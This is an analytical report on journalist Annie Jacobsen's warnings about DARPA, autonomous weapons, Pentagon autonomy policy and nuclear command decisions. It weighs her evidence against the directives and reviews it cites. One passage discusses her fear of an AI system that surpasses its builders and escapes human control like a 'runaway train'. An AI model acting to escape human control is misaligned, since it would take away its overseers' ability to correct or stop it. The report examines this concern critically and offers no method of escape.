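# Annie Jacobsen's warnings about autonomous weapons and military artificial intelligence

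## Who is Annie Jacobsen, and what is an autonomous weapon?

Annie Jacobsen is an American journalist who writes histories of secret military and intelligence programmes. In *The Pentagon's Brain* (2015), her history of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, she warned that the agency was steering the United States toward robots that hunt and kill people without a human decision. She also feared that the technology "may itself outstrip DARPA", a line the science writer Ann Finkbeiner quoted in her *Nature* review of the book.

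Most of her books cover subjects the government long declined to discuss. *Area 51* (2011) is about the secret test site in Nevada, and *Operation Paperclip* (2014) is about the German scientists, many of them former Nazis, whom the United States recruited after the Second World War. She returned to war and machines in *First Platoon* (2021), about the US military's drive to collect biometric data in Afghanistan, and *Nuclear War: A Scenario* (2024), which follows an imagined nuclear exchange minute by minute.

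She works mainly by interviewing people who took part, often after they have retired, and by reading declassified government papers. For *The Pentagon's Brain* she interviewed 71 people with ties to DARPA and drew on private documents, according to *An Uncensored Look into the Pentagon's Brain* (Shuye, 2016), a notice in Princeton's alumni magazine. Her website says her interviewees include neuroscientists building an artificial brain, cell biologists working on limb regeneration and a Nobel laureate whom she credits with inventing the laser. The book was a finalist for the 2016 Pulitzer Prize in history, and *Publishers Weekly* praised its objectivity.

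Finkbeiner, who had done her own reporting on some of the same scientists, was less impressed. She wrote that where secrecy left gaps in a story, Jacobsen set possibly related facts side by side and trusted the reader to connect them. For example, in the chapter on biological weapons, a Soviet defector briefs the Pentagon in 1992, DARPA starts a biowarfare programme in 1996, and in 1999 the defector becomes president of a company that wins a DARPA contract. Finkbeiner could not tell what she was supposed to conclude from this. She also thought that Jacobsen exaggerated the role of JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who have advised the US government on defence since 1960.

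The criticism affects how to read the warning. Interviews with insiders are good evidence of which projects existed and what the people on them thought, but much weaker evidence of what a classified programme is for, because the people who know usually cannot say.

### DARPA

The Soviet Union surprised Americans in October 1957 by putting the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. DARPA, originally called ARPA, was founded within months. Jacobsen credits President Eisenhower with creating it, while Cori Brosnahan, in *DARPA*, a 2018 interview with Jacobsen for the PBS series *American Experience*, credits Congress. Eisenhower and Congress both played a part. The new agency's job was to make sure that no rival's technology surprised the country again. DARPA has since described its purpose as creating and preventing strategic surprise, and the aim of creating surprise leads it to look for weapons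 nobody else has thought of.

Jacobsen told Brosnahan that DARPA's original statement to Congress still describes the agency, and that its mission is to create "vast weapon systems of the future". Its two founding programmes were more modest than that phrase suggests. According to Finkbeiner, VELA was meant to detect nuclear explosions so that the United States could verify a test ban, and DEFENDER worked on defences against enemy missiles. DARPA's work on drones, sensors and robotics came later.

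DARPA is a small agency. In Jacobsen's account, about 120 programme managers divide roughly $3 billion a year, an average of about $25 million each, and they can close one programme and put more money into another without going back to Congress. This is the public budget, and she suspects there may also be a hidden one. DARPA pays companies, universities and research centres to do all its research, then passes the results to the armed services and intelligence agencies.

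DARPA also deploys nothing. Jacobsen says the military services test and field what DARPA gives them and decide whether to use it. A DARPA project to build a robot therefore doesn't mean that anyone has decided to send that robot to war. She still calls DARPA the driver of the military-industrial complex. The two statements are compatible because whoever pays for the early research has a large say in which weapons the services can later choose from.

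### What makes a weapon autonomous

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for members of the US Congress, notes that governments have never agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons for use in international talks. Just Security, a law and policy journal, published a complaint in 2026 that people routinely use the related terms "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" interchangeably.

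The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once someone has activated it, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to attack it. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this definition functional and not physical, because it depends on what the person does, whatever the machine looks like.

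A remotely piloted drone is therefore not an autonomous weapon, because a crew on the ground flies it, picks the target and releases the weapon. The same aircraft with different software could be autonomous.

Homing missiles are harder to classify. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, described to Jordan Schneider a missile that homes in on radar. A pilot believes there is an enemy radar ahead and fires. Partway there, the missile switches on its seeker, finds a radar and destroys it. Nobody can supervise the missile in flight, and the radar might be on the roof of a school. The Pentagon still classes such "fire and forget" weapons as semi-autonomous, on the grounds that a person chose the target before launch and that tactics and training make it likely that the seeker will find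 only that target.

The directive allows an operator to pick a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank does not count as a specific group. So a missile fired at a column that an officer has identified is semi-autonomous, while a munition that circles over a district and attacks anything its image classifier labels as a Russian tank is autonomous, even if the two have the same hardware and produce the same explosion.

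Decision-support systems collect and interpret information but carry no warhead. They may suggest targets or courses of action to a commander, who formally decides. Horowitz's example is Maven Smart System, a dashboard that combines classified and open sources for senior US commanders. He worries more about this kind of software than about rogue drones because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. A commander who approves every suggestion is only nominally making the decision. CSIS goes further and proposes treating targeting software as a weapon system in its own right whenever it can select and attack targets without a person.

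Autonomous weapons as the Pentagon defines them are also old. Horowitz says that about 40 militaries have deployed them since the early 1980s, mostly for defence. Jacobsen's phrase "hunter-killer robot" has a much narrower meaning, a machine that goes out, finds people and kills them. So evidence that the United States owns autonomous weapons is not by itself evidence that it owns or wants the kind she fears.

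The standard terms for the human role are "in", "on" and "out of" the loop, and the Phalanx illustrates all three. It is a fast-firing cannon with its own radar that warships carry as a last defence against incoming missiles.

- If a sailor must approve each target before the gun fires, the sailor is in the loop.
- If too many missiles arrive at once, the sailor can switch on an algorithm that picks targets and fires unaided. A sailor who watches and can stop the gun is on the loop.
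- If the gun ran in that mode with nobody able to intervene, people would be out of the loop.

The difference between the last two can be small. An anti-ship missile may leave the crew only seconds to react, and a supervisor who has no time to see a mistake can rarely use the power to veto it. Few people object to the Phalanx, though, because it shoots at missiles over open water.

### Two standards of human control

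Campaigners and many governments want the law to require "meaningful human control". The phrase entered the debate in 2013 through Article 36, a small British campaign group named after the treaty clause that requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful. Its supporters generally take it to mean that people must understand what a weapon will do in the circumstances, direct it, and answer for each use of force.

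The Pentagon's standard is slightly older and much looser. Since 2012, its policy has required that weapons be designed to let the people in charge of them exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Judgment is a weaker demand than control, because a commander can exercise it well before the attack, when deciding to release a weapon into an area. The word "appropriate" also lets the level vary from one weapon to another. The directive's glossary of 17 terms does not include the phrase. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that senators used the same wording in a 2026 defence bill, also without specifying what the judgment would consist of.

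Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty, called the current directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical and legal problems. Horowitz thinks critics expect the wrong thing of the directive, which he says governs how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons. The duty to keep people responsible for attacks, he argues, comes from the law of war and from separate rules on the use of force. He describes the text fairly, but this means the directive offers little reassurance to anyone who doubts that the Pentagon respects those other rules.

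### Directive 3000.09

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the original directive in November 2012, nearly three years before Jacobsen's book came out. The Pentagon reissued it in January 2023, and Horowitz told Breaking Defense at the time that this was "not a major policy change". The directive requires certain weapons to pass two rounds of review by senior officials, but Horowitz said it does not prohibit any particular weapon.

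The first review takes place before "formal development", roughly the point at which a preliminary design is complete and full engineering begins. Two under secretaries (for policy and for research) and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. They must verify, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgment, that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended or else stop and request instructions, that it accounts for risks to non-targets, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. The second review takes place before the military fields the weapon, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. The panel now checks results rather than plans. It verifies that the weapon has been tested realistically, that operators are trained, that there is a clear way to switch functions off, that engineers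 can correct the software quickly, and that lawyers have done a full review.

Several kinds of weapon skip all this:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attack, which is where the Phalanx fits;
- since 2023, supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
- systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against equipment.

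Every exemption for autonomous weapons covers only attacks on equipment, so a robot that selected people as targets would always need the senior reviews. The Pentagon's rules therefore require special caution with Jacobsen's hunter-killer but do not forbid it.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the senior reviewers may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the reviews. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) excluded the legal review from any waiver. The 2023 waiver clause lacks that exclusion, but another paragraph still requires the services to carry out legal reviews, so the practical change may be small. The 2023 version is stricter in other places because it spells out the limits on area and the check on risks to non-targets, which the 2012 version did not.

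Outsiders cannot tell how this works in practice. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about specific weapons, a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any of them, so the public has no count of approvals, refusals or waivers.

The timing of the reviews matters especially for DARPA, Jacobsen's subject. The directive and the duty to design for human judgment apply to DARPA, as they do to every defence agency. But most of what DARPA funds is early research, and the senior officials do not review a weapon until formal development. A programme can run for years and settle many technical questions before then.

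On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive again and ordered annual reviews after that. The memorandum leaves the direction of the change open, calling both for AI systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter how a rushed update would prevent friendly fire, harm to civilians in host countries, and tampering by adversaries who want to provoke either one.

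A Pentagon official assured NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The phrase does not appear in the 2023 text, which instead defines an autonomous weapon as one whose operator's role can end once it is activated.

The 90 days ran out on 3 September. As of early December 2026, the January 2023 version still appears to be the latest public one, though this report may have missed a revision, and the memorandum provided for a classified annex. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has pressed ahead with the forces that the directive is supposed to govern. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported plans for a new four-star headquarters for drones and robots, which would begin operating by October 2027.

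## Why did The Pentagon's Brain conclude that DARPA was building toward machines beyond human control?

Jacobsen builds her argument in the last three chapters of *The Pentagon's Brain*. She repeated it in autumn 2015, in an adaptation for *Time* and in a Talks at Google lecture. She never lays it out formally, and she puts many of the claims as questions, but it has five steps:

1. DARPA's stated aims are never its only aims, and the sensors and drones of the Vietnam War grew into later weapons.
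2. The Pentagon's own plans, which run to 2038, point toward full autonomy.
3. DARPA's research on artificial limbs, brain implants and artificial brains also serves hunter-killer robots.
4. Officers and scientists have objected, and DARPA is finding ways around them.
5. Rivalry with other countries makes the work hard to stop, and it could end in a machine more intelligent than the people who built it.

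The evidence about the plans is fairly good, but the lecture's most alarming claim depends on poor evidence that DARPA is getting around its critics.

### DARPA's record since Vietnam

In the 1960s, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara asked the JASON scientists whether nuclear weapons could close the Ho Chi Minh trail, the jungle supply route into South Vietnam. As Jacobsen told the Google audience, the scientists advised against it because the enemy would cut a new trail around the damage. They proposed an "electronic fence" instead. Navy crews flew low over the trail and dropped sensors that picked up sound and vibration. The sensors transmitted to a circling aircraft, which relayed the signals to computers at a US airbase in Thailand, where staff chose targets for bombers.

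Jacobsen traces this idea to JSTARS, the airborne radar and computing system used in the 1991 Gulf War, and then to Combat Zones That See, DARPA's programme for watching cities with small drones and other sensors. According to Shuye's summary of the book, drones developed in a similar way, with research beginning in the 1960s and reaching the battlefield in 2001.

This is reasonably good evidence of how long military technology takes to mature, though the lecture's claim that "all sensor technology began" in Vietnam is wrong, since sonar and radar are decades older. It is much weaker evidence of hidden aims. Finkbeiner wrote that Jacobsen's chapter on the fence has little to do with DARPA. The fence was also a targeting system from the start, so it isn't a case of DARPA announcing a harmless purpose while hiding a lethal one, which is what Jacobsen suspects of the brain research.

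Jacobsen also makes a simpler argument that doesn't rely on history. She wrote in *Time* that healing soldiers is the job of the Department of Veterans Affairs, while DARPA's job is strategic surprise, and asked, "what are the classified brain programs really for?" The question is fair, because an agency with a military mission will look for military uses of whatever it funds. But the use could be as modest as getting an injured soldier back to duty.

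### The Pentagon's roadmap to 2038

Jacobsen bases her account of the Pentagon's intentions on two long-range plans. One, the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036*, sets out a progression of four levels. At the first, people operate the machine entirely. At the second, they delegate many functions to it. At the third, the machine carries out tasks by itself after a person gives broad permission. At the fourth, people give it goals and it works out the tasks without them. A note to the fourth level, which the book quotes, allows that a person could still step in during an emergency, though perhaps only after a significant delay.

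The second plan is the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2013-2038* (2014). *DOD looks 25 years ahead in unmanned vehicle roadmap* (Garamone, 2013) reports that it went to Congress in December 2013. Frank Kendall, the under secretary in charge of buying weapons, and Admiral James Winnefeld, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, approved it. It is not a DARPA document. Jacobsen had this right in 2015, although she later called the plan DARPA's. Because the plan covers the whole department, it is better evidence of what the armed forces meant to buy than a research agency's wish list would be, but weaker evidence of DARPA's own aims.

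The text partly supports her. It describes research as moving toward systems "able to make decisions and react without human interaction". A 2014 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine similarly described the Predator and Reaper drones as "just a waypoint on the road to fully autonomous systems".

Jacobsen leaves out a good deal, though. She quotes two sentences from the roadmap to explain that an autonomous aircraft is not under remote control, but stops just before it says that the Pentagon's drones were then remotely operated. For armed machines, the roadmap refers readers to Directive 3000.09. It also describes a future operation against an invented country called Norachi. A bird-shaped drone perches on a power line to watch a nuclear site, much like the pigeon drone in an Air Force video that Jacobsen describes. But piloted aircraft carry out the attack on a convoy, with drones in support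 and a crewed fighter as the command ship. The Department of Defense also reported that funding to develop and buy unmanned aircraft had fallen by 33.4% in a single year, which is hard to reconcile with a headlong rush.

Her treatment of the directive is worse, because she quotes only the first half of a safeguard and presents it as an order to build. Jacobsen writes that the hunter-killer robot is "Pentagon policy", because the 2012 directive mandates that "autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems shall be designed". She omits the rest of the sentence, which sets the Pentagon's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive permitted such weapons if they passed senior review, as C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016) reported, but it did not require them.

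Jacobsen has stronger evidence in a 2010 letter from Ashton Carter, then an under secretary of defense, who wrote that "unprecedented, perhaps unimagined degrees of autonomy" might be possible in military systems. Carter was commissioning a study, which the Defense Science Board published in 2012 as *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*. The board, a panel of outside experts, urged the Pentagon to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*. It also stressed that people supervise every autonomous system at some level. These documents show that the Pentagon wanted far more autonomy than it had, but not whether it wanted machines to choose whom to kill.

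### Artificial limbs and an artificial brain

In *Time*, Jacobsen claimed that DARPA's work on prosthetics and brain implants has a dual use in hunter-killer robots, which she said "might explain" the agency's interest in the brain. DARPA began a programme called Revolutionizing Prosthetics in 2005, when homemade bombs were maiming soldiers in Iraq. One contractor, DEKA, worked on a robotic arm, and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory worked on one that the wearer would control by thought. DARPA also paid for brain implants. More than 300,000 of the 2.5 million Americans who served in Iraq and Afghanistan had come home with brain injuries, and the agency said it wanted to restore their minds and memories.

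Jacobsen's reasons vary in quality. Men who used the robotic arm told her that it worked less well than it looked on television, and that at home they went back to a hook designed in the 1920s. But the arm may just have been a disappointing product. DARPA also refused to let her interview soldiers with brain implants, which patient privacy could explain. Jacobsen said that scientists she interviewed thought DARPA expected brain-computer interfaces to lead to artificial intelligence. That is better evidence because it comes from people close to the work.

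DARPA's neurotechnology research produced real medical results. One project it funded improved people's memory by 36% on specific recall tasks, according to Asimov Press' *DARPA Neurotechnology*, but it never became a product. The article estimates that neurotechnology has made up about 3% of DARPA's projects since 2010, which is a small part of the agency's work but a large effort by the standards of brain science.

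In spring 2014, Jacobsen visited Garrett Kenyon at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Kenyon's team was simulating the primate visual system on parts of a $100 million supercomputer that had been the world's fastest in 2008. He wanted to learn how brains recognise things, and said that until researchers understood this, "computers are blind". He described neuroscientists as trapped in "a bubble of ignorance" and said nobody could yet build a circuit that mimicked the brain, though he didn't think artificial intelligence was "that far away". He objected to the use Jacobsen feared, saying, "I think robot assassins are a very bad idea for a number of reasons." Even leaving morals and politics aside, he thought the technical obstacles were enormous.

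Kenyon is the closest Jacobsen comes to an inside witness, and he opposed the weapon and doubted that anyone could build it soon. His opposition doesn't settle the matter, because researchers have little say over what DARPA does with their results. He also supports one step in her argument, since a machine that hunts people must first be able to recognise them. But that ability came from a different approach. By the time of her visit, neural networks trained on huge collections of labelled photographs were already outperforming older methods without a faithful model of a primate's brain.

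Jacobsen had a better example of dual use in the bomb-disposal robot. At Google she said that bombs costing about $25 had caused 63% of coalition deaths, and that the Pentagon had spent $6 billion trying to defeat them. One thing that worked was the Talon, a small tracked robot that inspects bombs and can dismantle them by remote control. Bomb technicians told her that it saved lives, and she accepted this. In the book she describes an armed successor with a machine gun and a rocket launcher, which an operator can control from half a mile away. The link between the two robots requires no speculation, but a person still fires the gun, so the example shows how a life-saving robot can become a weapon without showing that it becomes an autonomous one.

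### Distrust, oxytocin and JASON

After the lecture, a man in the audience said that in the 1990s he had worked on training for Aegis cruisers, US warships whose combat system tracks incoming aircraft and missiles and can fire at them. He and his colleagues had told crews that the computer was smarter than they were and understood the battle better, "and when the computer says shoot, just shoot". This had troubled him, and he asked how responsible citizens can stop a weapon that controls its own fire and has serious bugs when the government can keep very large projects secret for years.

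Jacobsen called it a great question but answered a different one. She said many generals and drone operators had disliked the plan for autonomous weapons up to 2038, and that Carter had called their reaction "unfortunate negative feedback". The Pentagon responded with a course on robot ethics, which produced more dissent because people objected that robots have no ethics. In her estimation, DARPA was now working on the answer. She said its innocuously named Narrative Networks programme was working with oxytocin, a brain chemical that affects trust and fear, and she invited the audience to "put A and B together".

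Jacobsen's reply didn't explain how anyone outside the Navy could discover a software fault, or who could withdraw the weapon if they did. She came closest when she praised "an alert and knowledgeable citizenry", Eisenhower's phrase. The man's story is also better evidence for her thesis than her reply was. If he remembered it correctly, his team deliberately taught automation bias through ordinary training, without using a hormone.

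Jacobsen was right that soldiers distrusted these machines. Lawfare's *Defense Science Board on Autonomous Systems* quotes the board's 2012 finding of a "lack of trust among operators". The board blamed this distrust largely on the military's habit of rushing drones and robots to war without enough training or support. In a passage quoted by the journalist Sandra Erwin, the board also complained that the word "autonomy" made some military leaders picture computers "taking uncontrolled action".

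The remedies on record are ordinary engineering responses to distrust. In its next study of autonomy, the Defense Science Board wanted to build trust in autonomous systems while also making them more trustworthy. The National Interest's *The Pentagon Worries That We Don't Trust Our Drones* quotes the Board's demand that these systems let "other machine or human teammates" step in and stop them. This isn't wholly reassuring, since the teammate that steps in could be another machine.

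DARPA's summary page, *Narrative Networks*, describes a programme to study why some stories build support for terrorism, how they contribute to radicalisation among foreign populations, and whether they could help treat post-traumatic stress. Part of the research measured how stories affect hormones and neurotransmitters, so Jacobsen's mention of oxytocin is plausible. However, she suspected DARPA of wanting to alter people's hormones to produce trust, whereas this research examined how stories change hormones. The page does not mention robots or American officers.

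The science doesn't support Jacobsen much either. Finkbeiner notes that she refers to a 2005 experiment by Michael Kosfeld and colleagues and wonders whether the military might inject soldiers with oxytocin to make them trust robots. In that experiment, people who had inhaled the hormone entrusted more money to a stranger, but the effect disappeared when a random draw replaced the stranger. If anything, this suggests that oxytocin would do little to increase trust in a machine, and later researchers have struggled to reproduce even the original result.

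JASON is the other obstacle that Jacobsen thinks DARPA removed. She told the Google audience that elderly JASON members had shown her a report "saying DARPA should not be doing this", because brain research was leading toward brain control. She said DARPA had then pushed the group aside in favour of the Defense Science Board. The report was most likely *Human Performance* (Williams, 2008), which fits Finkbeiner's description of the JASON study in the book. But its subject was how adversaries might exploit drugs, training and brain implants to improve their soldiers, which the Pentagon's research and engineering office had asked JASON to study.

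The scientists saw a "potential for abuses", and they expected ethical considerations to limit what the US military would do. But they called scenarios of non-invasive brain control "unrealistic". Reading the brain through the skull yielded only tens of bits a minute, and the most advanced control of behaviour through implants was steering a rat through a maze. They advised the United States to monitor foreign work and keep up its own research. They did not tell DARPA to stop in either the summary or the recommendations. Williams and the other scientists called a DARPA proposal for a system that would respond to a soldier's subconscious recognition of a target "an interesting test case".

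DARPA did drop JASON, but in 2002, after the group refused to let the agency choose its new members. The decision can't have been a response to a 2008 report. The Defense Science Board, which Jacobsen called an in-house Pentagon organisation, is an advisory committee to the defense secretary and is older than DARPA.

### Rivalry and the runaway machine

In *Time*, Jacobsen asks whether it would be a "Sputnik-like surprise" if Russia, China or another country presented the first artificially intelligent machine. DARPA was founded because of Sputnik, so its answer has to be yes, and it would find it very hard to be the first to stop. This part of her argument doesn't depend on hidden aims, and would hold even if everyone at the Pentagon disliked killer robots. Steve Omohundro, a physicist and AI expert she quotes, believed that the arms race had already begun. Still, restraint is possible despite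 rivalry. In 1995, governments agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely.

Jacobsen then goes much further, asking whether DARPA might create "a mechanical rival" that soon surpasses human intelligence and cannot be stopped, "like a runaway train". This danger is different from that of an autonomous weapon. A munition with a crude image classifier can kill the wrong people after its operators can no longer recall it, while a highly intelligent system could escape control without carrying any weapon. Jacobsen quotes a warning in which Stephen Hawking and his co-authors separated the two problems, saying that who controls AI matters in the short term and whether anyone can control it matters in the long term.

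Nearly all the evidence in The Pentagon's Brain concerns weapons. Jacobsen's evidence for machines beyond human control is Hawking's warning and Kenyon's hunch that artificial intelligence was not far off. The worry was reasonable in 2015, but the sensors, roadmaps and prosthetic arms give it little support.

### The reviews, and what secrecy can excuse

Finkbeiner thought some of the book's stories were straightforward and firmly tied to DARPA, such as the one about SIMNET, a networked war game from the 1980s that the military used in 1990 to rehearse a war in the Middle East. She objected to Jacobsen's bridging gaps with loosely related facts, above all in the closing chapters, which move from a JASON report to oxytocin, and from limb regeneration and cloning to hunter-killer robots. Finkbeiner called this "argument-by-juxtaposition", which she considered effective in fiction but unconvincing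 in non-fiction. She also complained that Jacobsen never asks how DARPA stays ahead of the next war, or whether its flexibility has drawbacks. But she found the book exciting, called its message serious, and agreed that it raises an important question about the risk of developing lethal technologies in secret.

Other reviewers were kinder to the book and tested its claims less. Kirkus Reviews praised its "intrigue and high stakes of a spy novel", while Mother Jones called it "fascinating and terrifying" and singled out the killer robots. The historian Jeremy Kuzmarov, whose review also ran on the History News Network, called it the most comprehensive history of DARPA to date.

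Kuzmarov's review illustrates Finkbeiner's complaint. He wrote that the Pentagon's roadmaps call for insects fitted with tiny bombs, but the book attributes that idea to an analyst at the RAND Corporation. He also wrote that DARPA's scientists had already developed "hunter-killer robotic drones" in the war on terror, although people operated those drones. Jacobsen had placed the old idea, the official plan and the existing drones close together, and Kuzmarov, a sympathetic historian, merged them.

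The best defence of Jacobsen's method is that secret programmes leave only indirect evidence, so anyone who waits for proof will be decades late. She guessed that DARPA's public work was only a small part of what it did, and she had some support for this. Lockheed cleared about 10,000 employees to work on stealth aircraft, and the government kept the F-117 officially secret until 1988. One of her sources had a personnel record that placed him at the Pentagon during years he spent at Area 51. She also described a public laboratory in California whose work on regrowing limbs DARPA could take into classified programmes.

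All of this justifies asking questions and distrusting official descriptions, but it doesn't show which secret programmes exist. Jacobsen notes that Congress failed to pass a ban on human cloning in 2007, and concludes, "So the Defense Department could be cloning now." The same reasoning would support suspecting the department of almost anything Congress has not banned.

Secrecy does not excuse the weakest parts of her case either, since they rest on papers that were never secret. Anyone could have read the JASON report or the rest of the directive's sentence in 2015.

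## How did her warning change between 2015 and 2024?

In 2015 Jacobsen feared a machine that would surpass the people who built it. By 2024 she was warning mainly about people: a president with six minutes to decide on nuclear war, and officers who have rehearsed their part so often that they would almost certainly carry it out. She never announced a change of mind, and she still believed that DARPA was building the weapons of the future. But her main concern had shifted from the machine to the procedure people follow, which makes keeping a person in charge a much less reassuring safeguard.

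### Robotic warfare in 2018

By January 2018 Jacobsen was describing robotic warfare as settled policy, telling Brosnahan that the plan to 2038 made it certain. She also said the Pentagon wants hunter-killer drones that can swim, crawl, walk, run or fly at 13,000 miles an hour; none of these abilities makes a weapon autonomous.

Jacobsen thought robots had received so much money because of the cheap homemade bombs used in Iraq and Afghanistan, the one threat she believed DARPA had not mastered. Her account explains the robots' origin as a response to an obvious problem, without assuming a hidden purpose.

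She again reported that commanders and drone operators distrusted unmanned weapons for lacking morality and making too many mistakes. Bomb-disposal technicians, however, were grateful for their robots. Jacobsen called this contrast a conundrum, but bomb-disposal robots are not meant to kill anyone. The commanders' two complaints are also separate problems, since better engineering can reduce mistakes but no amount of testing can give a weapon morality.

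She told Brosnahan that "the real problem" was money, because the chief executives of defence contractors decide which classified DARPA weapons to finance and stand to profit from them. As evidence she cited the Defense Science Board, which she described as consisting entirely of retired or current contractors. But the board only advises, and in the same interview she said that DARPA's programme managers divide up the money. It is still plausible that board members with a financial interest influence those managers' decisions.

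Neither artificial intelligence nor a machine smarter than its makers comes up in the interview.

### First Platoon and the identification of people

*First Platoon* (2021) is about young American soldiers in Afghanistan who unknowingly became part of a Pentagon effort to collect biometric data on 85% of the population. Explaining the book's argument three years later, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Annie Jacobsen*, Jacobsen said that fingerprints, facial images, iris scans and DNA allow an army to "tag, track and locate people". In the war zone, the sequence was "find, fix, finish". Soldiers found a man through his biometrics, fixed his position, perhaps in a moving car, and called in a drone strike.

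This was more relevant to the hunter-killer than the prosthetic arms had been, because a weapon that hunts a particular person has to identify that person, and the military was building the database for it. But people still tracked the man and ordered the strike, so a false match could kill the wrong person without any autonomous weapon. She didn't say how many strikes depended on a biometric match. An iris scan can't identify a man in a car from the air, so the military must have relied heavily on other intelligence too.

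She then applied the argument to life in the United States. While she was reporting the book, the police chief of El Segundo, a Los Angeles suburb full of defence contractors, asked her to walk down the block, turn the corner and come back. He barely moved his phone, but by the time she reached him, its facial recognition software had found her name, pictures and facts about her. Jacobsen said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that private companies had in effect done the Pentagon's biometric work for it, because people post their own faces online. One of the lead engineers on ARGUS-IS, an airborne surveillance camera that had outraged the public during the war on terror, agreed with her that people now give away more information than his camera could ever collect.

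### The six-minute window

One of the central numbers in *Nuclear War: A Scenario* (2024) came from Jacobsen's research on DARPA. She found it in the papers of Herb York, the agency's first chief scientist. JASON scientists had calculated that a Soviet missile would take 26 minutes and 40 seconds to reach the American east coast. The book is about what people would do during that time.

In the scenario she summarised for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, North Korea fires a missile at Washington without warning. A satellite detects the rocket's exhaust within a second, and ground radars confirm the attack after about nine minutes. American policy allows launch on warning, which means firing back before the first bomb lands. The president therefore has about six minutes to choose from a list of strikes, and needs nobody's permission. Missiles leave their silos a minute after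 the order, and nobody can call them back. To reach North Korea they must fly over Russia, whose leaders rely on poor early-warning satellites. They mistake the missiles for an attack and fire, and the war is over 72 minutes after it began.

The six-minute figure comes from Ronald Reagan's memoirs. Jacobsen acknowledged that other people have reported different numbers. She told the Lex Fridman Podcast that "speed is not conducive to wisdom," and that argument would still hold if the president had ten minutes.

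The lack of time is a bigger problem when a president is poorly informed. Two former defence secretaries, Leon Panetta and Bill Perry, told Jacobsen that most presidents know very little about their role in a nuclear war. Ted Postol, an MIT physicist familiar with the list of strikes, worried that the list was so simplified that a president would hardly know what he was authorising. The president's military advisers might also press him to order a large attack immediately, which insiders call "jamming the president".

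She also doesn't expect anyone further down the chain of command to stop a launch. The head of Strategic Command, which runs the US nuclear forces, commands 150,000 people who have been rehearsing nuclear war. She asked Glen McDuff, a weapons engineer at Los Alamos, whether the commander might defy an order to launch, and he told her she had a better chance of winning the lottery. She added that the commander might refuse if he thought the president was behaving erratically, though she called that "radical territory".

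Her evidence about nuclear war is better than her evidence about robots was in 2015, when she was often guessing at the purpose of classified research. Panetta, Perry and Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, had held senior posts in the system they described. But her sources were partly self-selected. She said many agreed to speak because they were near the end of their lives and feared that nuclear war had become more likely.

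She overreaches when she treats retaliation as automatic. Perry told her, "Once we know a missile is coming, we prepare to launch," but a president who has prepared to launch can still decide to wait. She dismissed the specialists who insist on such distinctions as "pundits with PhDs". In Conversations with Tyler's *Annie Jacobsen on Nuclear War, Intelligence Operations, and Conspiracy Realities* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asked her how likely the United States was to fire back if Russia or China launched everything by mistake. Jacobsen called it certain, citing her interviews with people who had the power to make it happen. Cowen put the chance at 60 to 70%, because an official is unlikely to tell a journalist that he wouldn't do his job. Nobody has the evidence to determine the probability, but Cowen's objection is a good one, and it applies to anything she learned by asking officers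 what they would do.

### From runaway machine to rehearsed procedure

In 2015, Jacobsen warned that a machine might become too clever for anyone to stop. *Nuclear War* describes machinery that is old and in places crude. Jacobsen said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that nuclear command runs on analogue systems, which makes it hard to hack, and the president proves his identity by reading a code from a card. Russia's satellites can mistake sunlight for a missile launch. In 1979 somebody at the Pentagon loaded a training tape by mistake, and Perry, then a senior official there, was told that more than a thousand Soviet missiles were coming. He was about to tell the president when a second call reported the error. Machines still cause trouble in this account by giving people bad information, but in 1979 a person caught the mistake.

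She also denied that new technology was making intercontinental missiles more dangerous. She told 80,000 Hours that their flight time depends on physics and "will never change", and she suspected that new systems had more to do with the military-industrial complex looking for work than with safety. This differs sharply from her 2015 warning about a runaway train, although she still distrusted contractors, as she had in 2018.

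The larger change is in how she sees human decision-makers. In 2018 she treated them as a safeguard, because commanders had the moral sense that robots lack, but in her 2024 account they are part of the process that leads to a launch. A person must already order a nuclear launch and has complete legal authority to do so, yet he has no time to think, may not understand the options and is surrounded by people trained to carry out whatever he picks. If she is right, requiring a human decision before a weapon fires achieves little unless the human has the time and knowledge to make one.

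The two warnings are compatible. A robot might kill without a human decision, and a president might have too little time to make a real one. But they call for different remedies, because neither banning autonomous weapons nor giving presidents more than six minutes to decide would address both problems.

### What she said about AI

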